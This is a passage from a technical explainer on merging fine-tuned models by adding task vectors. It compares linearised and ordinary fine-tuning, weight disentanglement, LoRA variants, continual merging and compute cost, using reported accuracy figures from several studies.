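ImageNet accuracy was within a point for all three methods. Post-hoc linearisation does well at forgetting because its main weakness, low accuracy on the task, doesn't matter when the aim is to forget that task.

The advantage in merging depends on how much single-task accuracy the linear model loses. With a convolutional CLIP model, linearised fine-tuning again merged better (81.1% against 79.1%). A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels needs a new head for every task. With this model, linearised fine-tuning kept more of its single-task accuracy (66.1% against 52.2%), but its merged model was worse (41.8% against 54.9%).

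### Merging does not require linearity

The 2026 survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes adding task vectors as implicitly assuming local linearity, and notes that this assumption may fail when the weights move far. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether merging depends on local linearity by merging task vectors in the linearised model. This worked 10 to 14 points worse than merging them in the real model, so merging after full fine-tuning also uses the non-linear part of each task vector.

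They argue that the condition for merging is *weight disentanglement*. For two tasks it requires that

- f(x; w₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; w₀ + τ₁) for inputs from task 1
- f(x; w₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; w₀ + τ₂) for inputs from task 2
- f(x; w₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; w₀) for all other inputs,

and that the same holds when the vectors are scaled up or down. Each vector changes the model only on its own task's inputs.

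A network can meet this condition without being linear in its weights. One example is f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, with all four weights starting at 1. Task 1 has only inputs with x₂ = 0 and its target is 9x₁, while task 2 has only inputs with x₁ = 0 and its target is 4x₂. Fine-tuning moves a₁ and b₁ to 3 for the first task, and a₂ and b₂ to 2 for the second. Adding both changes to the initial weights gives 9x₁ + 4x₂, which is correct on both tasks. But post-hoc linearisation of the first change gives 5x₁ on task 1, which is half of the gain from x₁ to 9x₁.

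Merging models by adding their task vectors can also fail when the model is linear. Suppose f(x) = w·x starts at w = 1, and one task requires 9x on positive inputs while another requires 4x on negative inputs. The task vectors are 8 and 3, and adding both to w gives 12x, which is wrong for both tasks. So whether a merge succeeds does not show whether fine-tuning was linear.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested this on real networks by training randomly initialised ViT-B/32 networks on the eight tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an average of 48.5% on single tasks and linearised fine-tuning 27.8%. After merging, they scored 5.5% and 3.8%, against 5.3% for the untrained network. The merged linearised model was no better than guessing even though its vectors add up exactly, so disentanglement has to come from pretraining. Pretraining also makes the gradient features much more useful, since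 linearised training was 21 points behind full training from a random start and only about 4 to 6 points behind from CLIP's weights. With the randomly initialised ViT-L/14, the linearised model was ahead, at 24.8% against 18.0%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting in the larger network.

In the linearised model, if the kernel gives car photographs almost no similarity to aerial photographs, training on one hardly changes the model's outputs on the other. In a pretrained ViT-B/32, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the kernel's eigenfunctions for an aerial-photograph task were concentrated on that task's images and weak on car images. They were much less concentrated in a randomly initialised network.

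Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, point out that disentanglement describes the desired result but not what in a pretrained network causes it. They prove that it holds if different tasks rely on separate internal features, meaning separate columns of each weight matrix. The proof assumes the linear approximation, which does not hold for CLIP under full fine-tuning. They also show that this specialisation would make the columns for different tasks perpendicular, and report that the angles between columns in a pretrained ViT-B/16 cluster tightly around 90 degrees. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular too.

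Comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) separate linearity from disentanglement more directly. The paper proposes training only the attention layers, using ordinary non-linear fine-tuning. At the best scale, this gave a merged accuracy of 78.2% with ViT-B/32, close to the 78.9% of linearised fine-tuning. With ViT-L/14, the two methods scored 88.0% and 88.2%. Linearised fine-tuning depended much less on the scale. Without any scaling, its accuracy on ViT-B/32 fell only to 77.4%, while that of attention-only training fell to 22.5%.

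Linearity also makes interference between tasks easy to calculate. In the linearised model, adding τ₂ changes the output on a task 1 image by ∇f(x; w₀) · τ₂. The average squared change over task 1's images is

τ₂ᵀ G₁ τ₂,

where G₁ is the average outer product of those images' gradient features. Someone training on task 2 can therefore penalise interference with task 1 by using G₁, without seeing task 1's images. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* uses this penalty with the K-FAC approximation of G₁. It raised the merged accuracy of linearised ViT-B/32 models from 78.9% to 86.1%, and cut accuracy on forgotten tasks from 9.3% to 2.8%. The models were already linear, so the gain came from reducing interference.

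Sommariva and colleagues' method trains an ordinary network to imitate a linearised one and adds a similar penalty. Imitation did most to make the network respond linearly to weight changes, and the penalty did most to confine each task's effect to its own images. The penalty alone came closer than imitation alone to the full method's merged accuracy. Sommariva and colleagues conclude that localised effects matter most and that strict linearity is unnecessary. At forgetting, however, their network reached only 9.6%, much worse than the penalised linearised models.

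Derivatives at the pretrained weights also work poorly for merging models. Hidekel and Raviv adjust a merged model's coefficients using derivatives of its outputs along each task vector. The adjustment raised average accuracy on six tasks from 87.5% to 90.6% when they took the derivatives at the merged model, but lowered it to 83.7% when they took them at the pretrained weights.

### LoRA, continual merging and cost

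Linearising every weight slows the model down, because each prediction needs a Jacobian-vector product. In Sommariva and colleagues' timings on ViT-L/14, a training step took 1,914 milliseconds with linearised fine-tuning and 988 with full fine-tuning. A forward pass took 1,152 milliseconds with the finished linearised model and 364 with the fully fine-tuned one. Training happens only once, but the merged linearised model is slower every time someone uses it.

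*Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2023) linearises the model only in the LoRA weights and keeps the pretrained weights fixed. At LoRA's usual starting point, the gradient for A is zero, so training a model linearised there changes only B and leaves A at its random starting values.

Sommariva and colleagues compared merged models trained with LoRA, again by average accuracy.

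| Method | ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | ViT-B/32, 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, ordinary training | 72.6% | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| LoRA, linearised training | 75.9% | 87.1% | 75.5% |
| LoRA, ordinary training, best special merging method | 77.9% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| LoRA, imitation of a linearised network plus penalty | 87.5% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Linearisation helps most with 14 tasks, where there are more chances for interference. With eight tasks, a better method of combining ordinary LoRA updates improves results more than linearised training does, without slowing the network.

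*Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* uses linearised fine-tuning when tasks arrive one after another and earlier data are no longer available. It trains a linearised CLIP ViT-B/16 on each new task, merges the result into the running model, and then corrects the merged model's features. On Office-31, which has images of the same kinds of object from three sources, merging alone gave 92.91% accuracy, linearised training raised this to 93.79%, and the correction raised it to 94.05%. Most of the gain from linearisation came from the webcam images, where accuracy rose from 91.95% to 97.32%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 149 images, which would make the rise eight images. Accuracy on the Amazon product images fell slightly.

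The full method averaged 72.54% when new classes kept arriving, compared with 70.79% for the best competing method that also used constant memory and 87.38% for training on all the data at once. Linear fine-tuning may limit the method when new tasks differ greatly from CLIP's training data, according to the paper.

The merging idea also extends to preference training. Sommariva and colleagues trained two copies of a one-billion-weight Llama model, one to give more helpful answers and the other to give shorter ones, and added the two weight changes in different proportions. Preference accuracy was highest with linearised training, slightly lower with an ordinary network trained to imitate a linearised one, and lowest with standard training. The study did not test whether standard preference training stayed close to the linear model.
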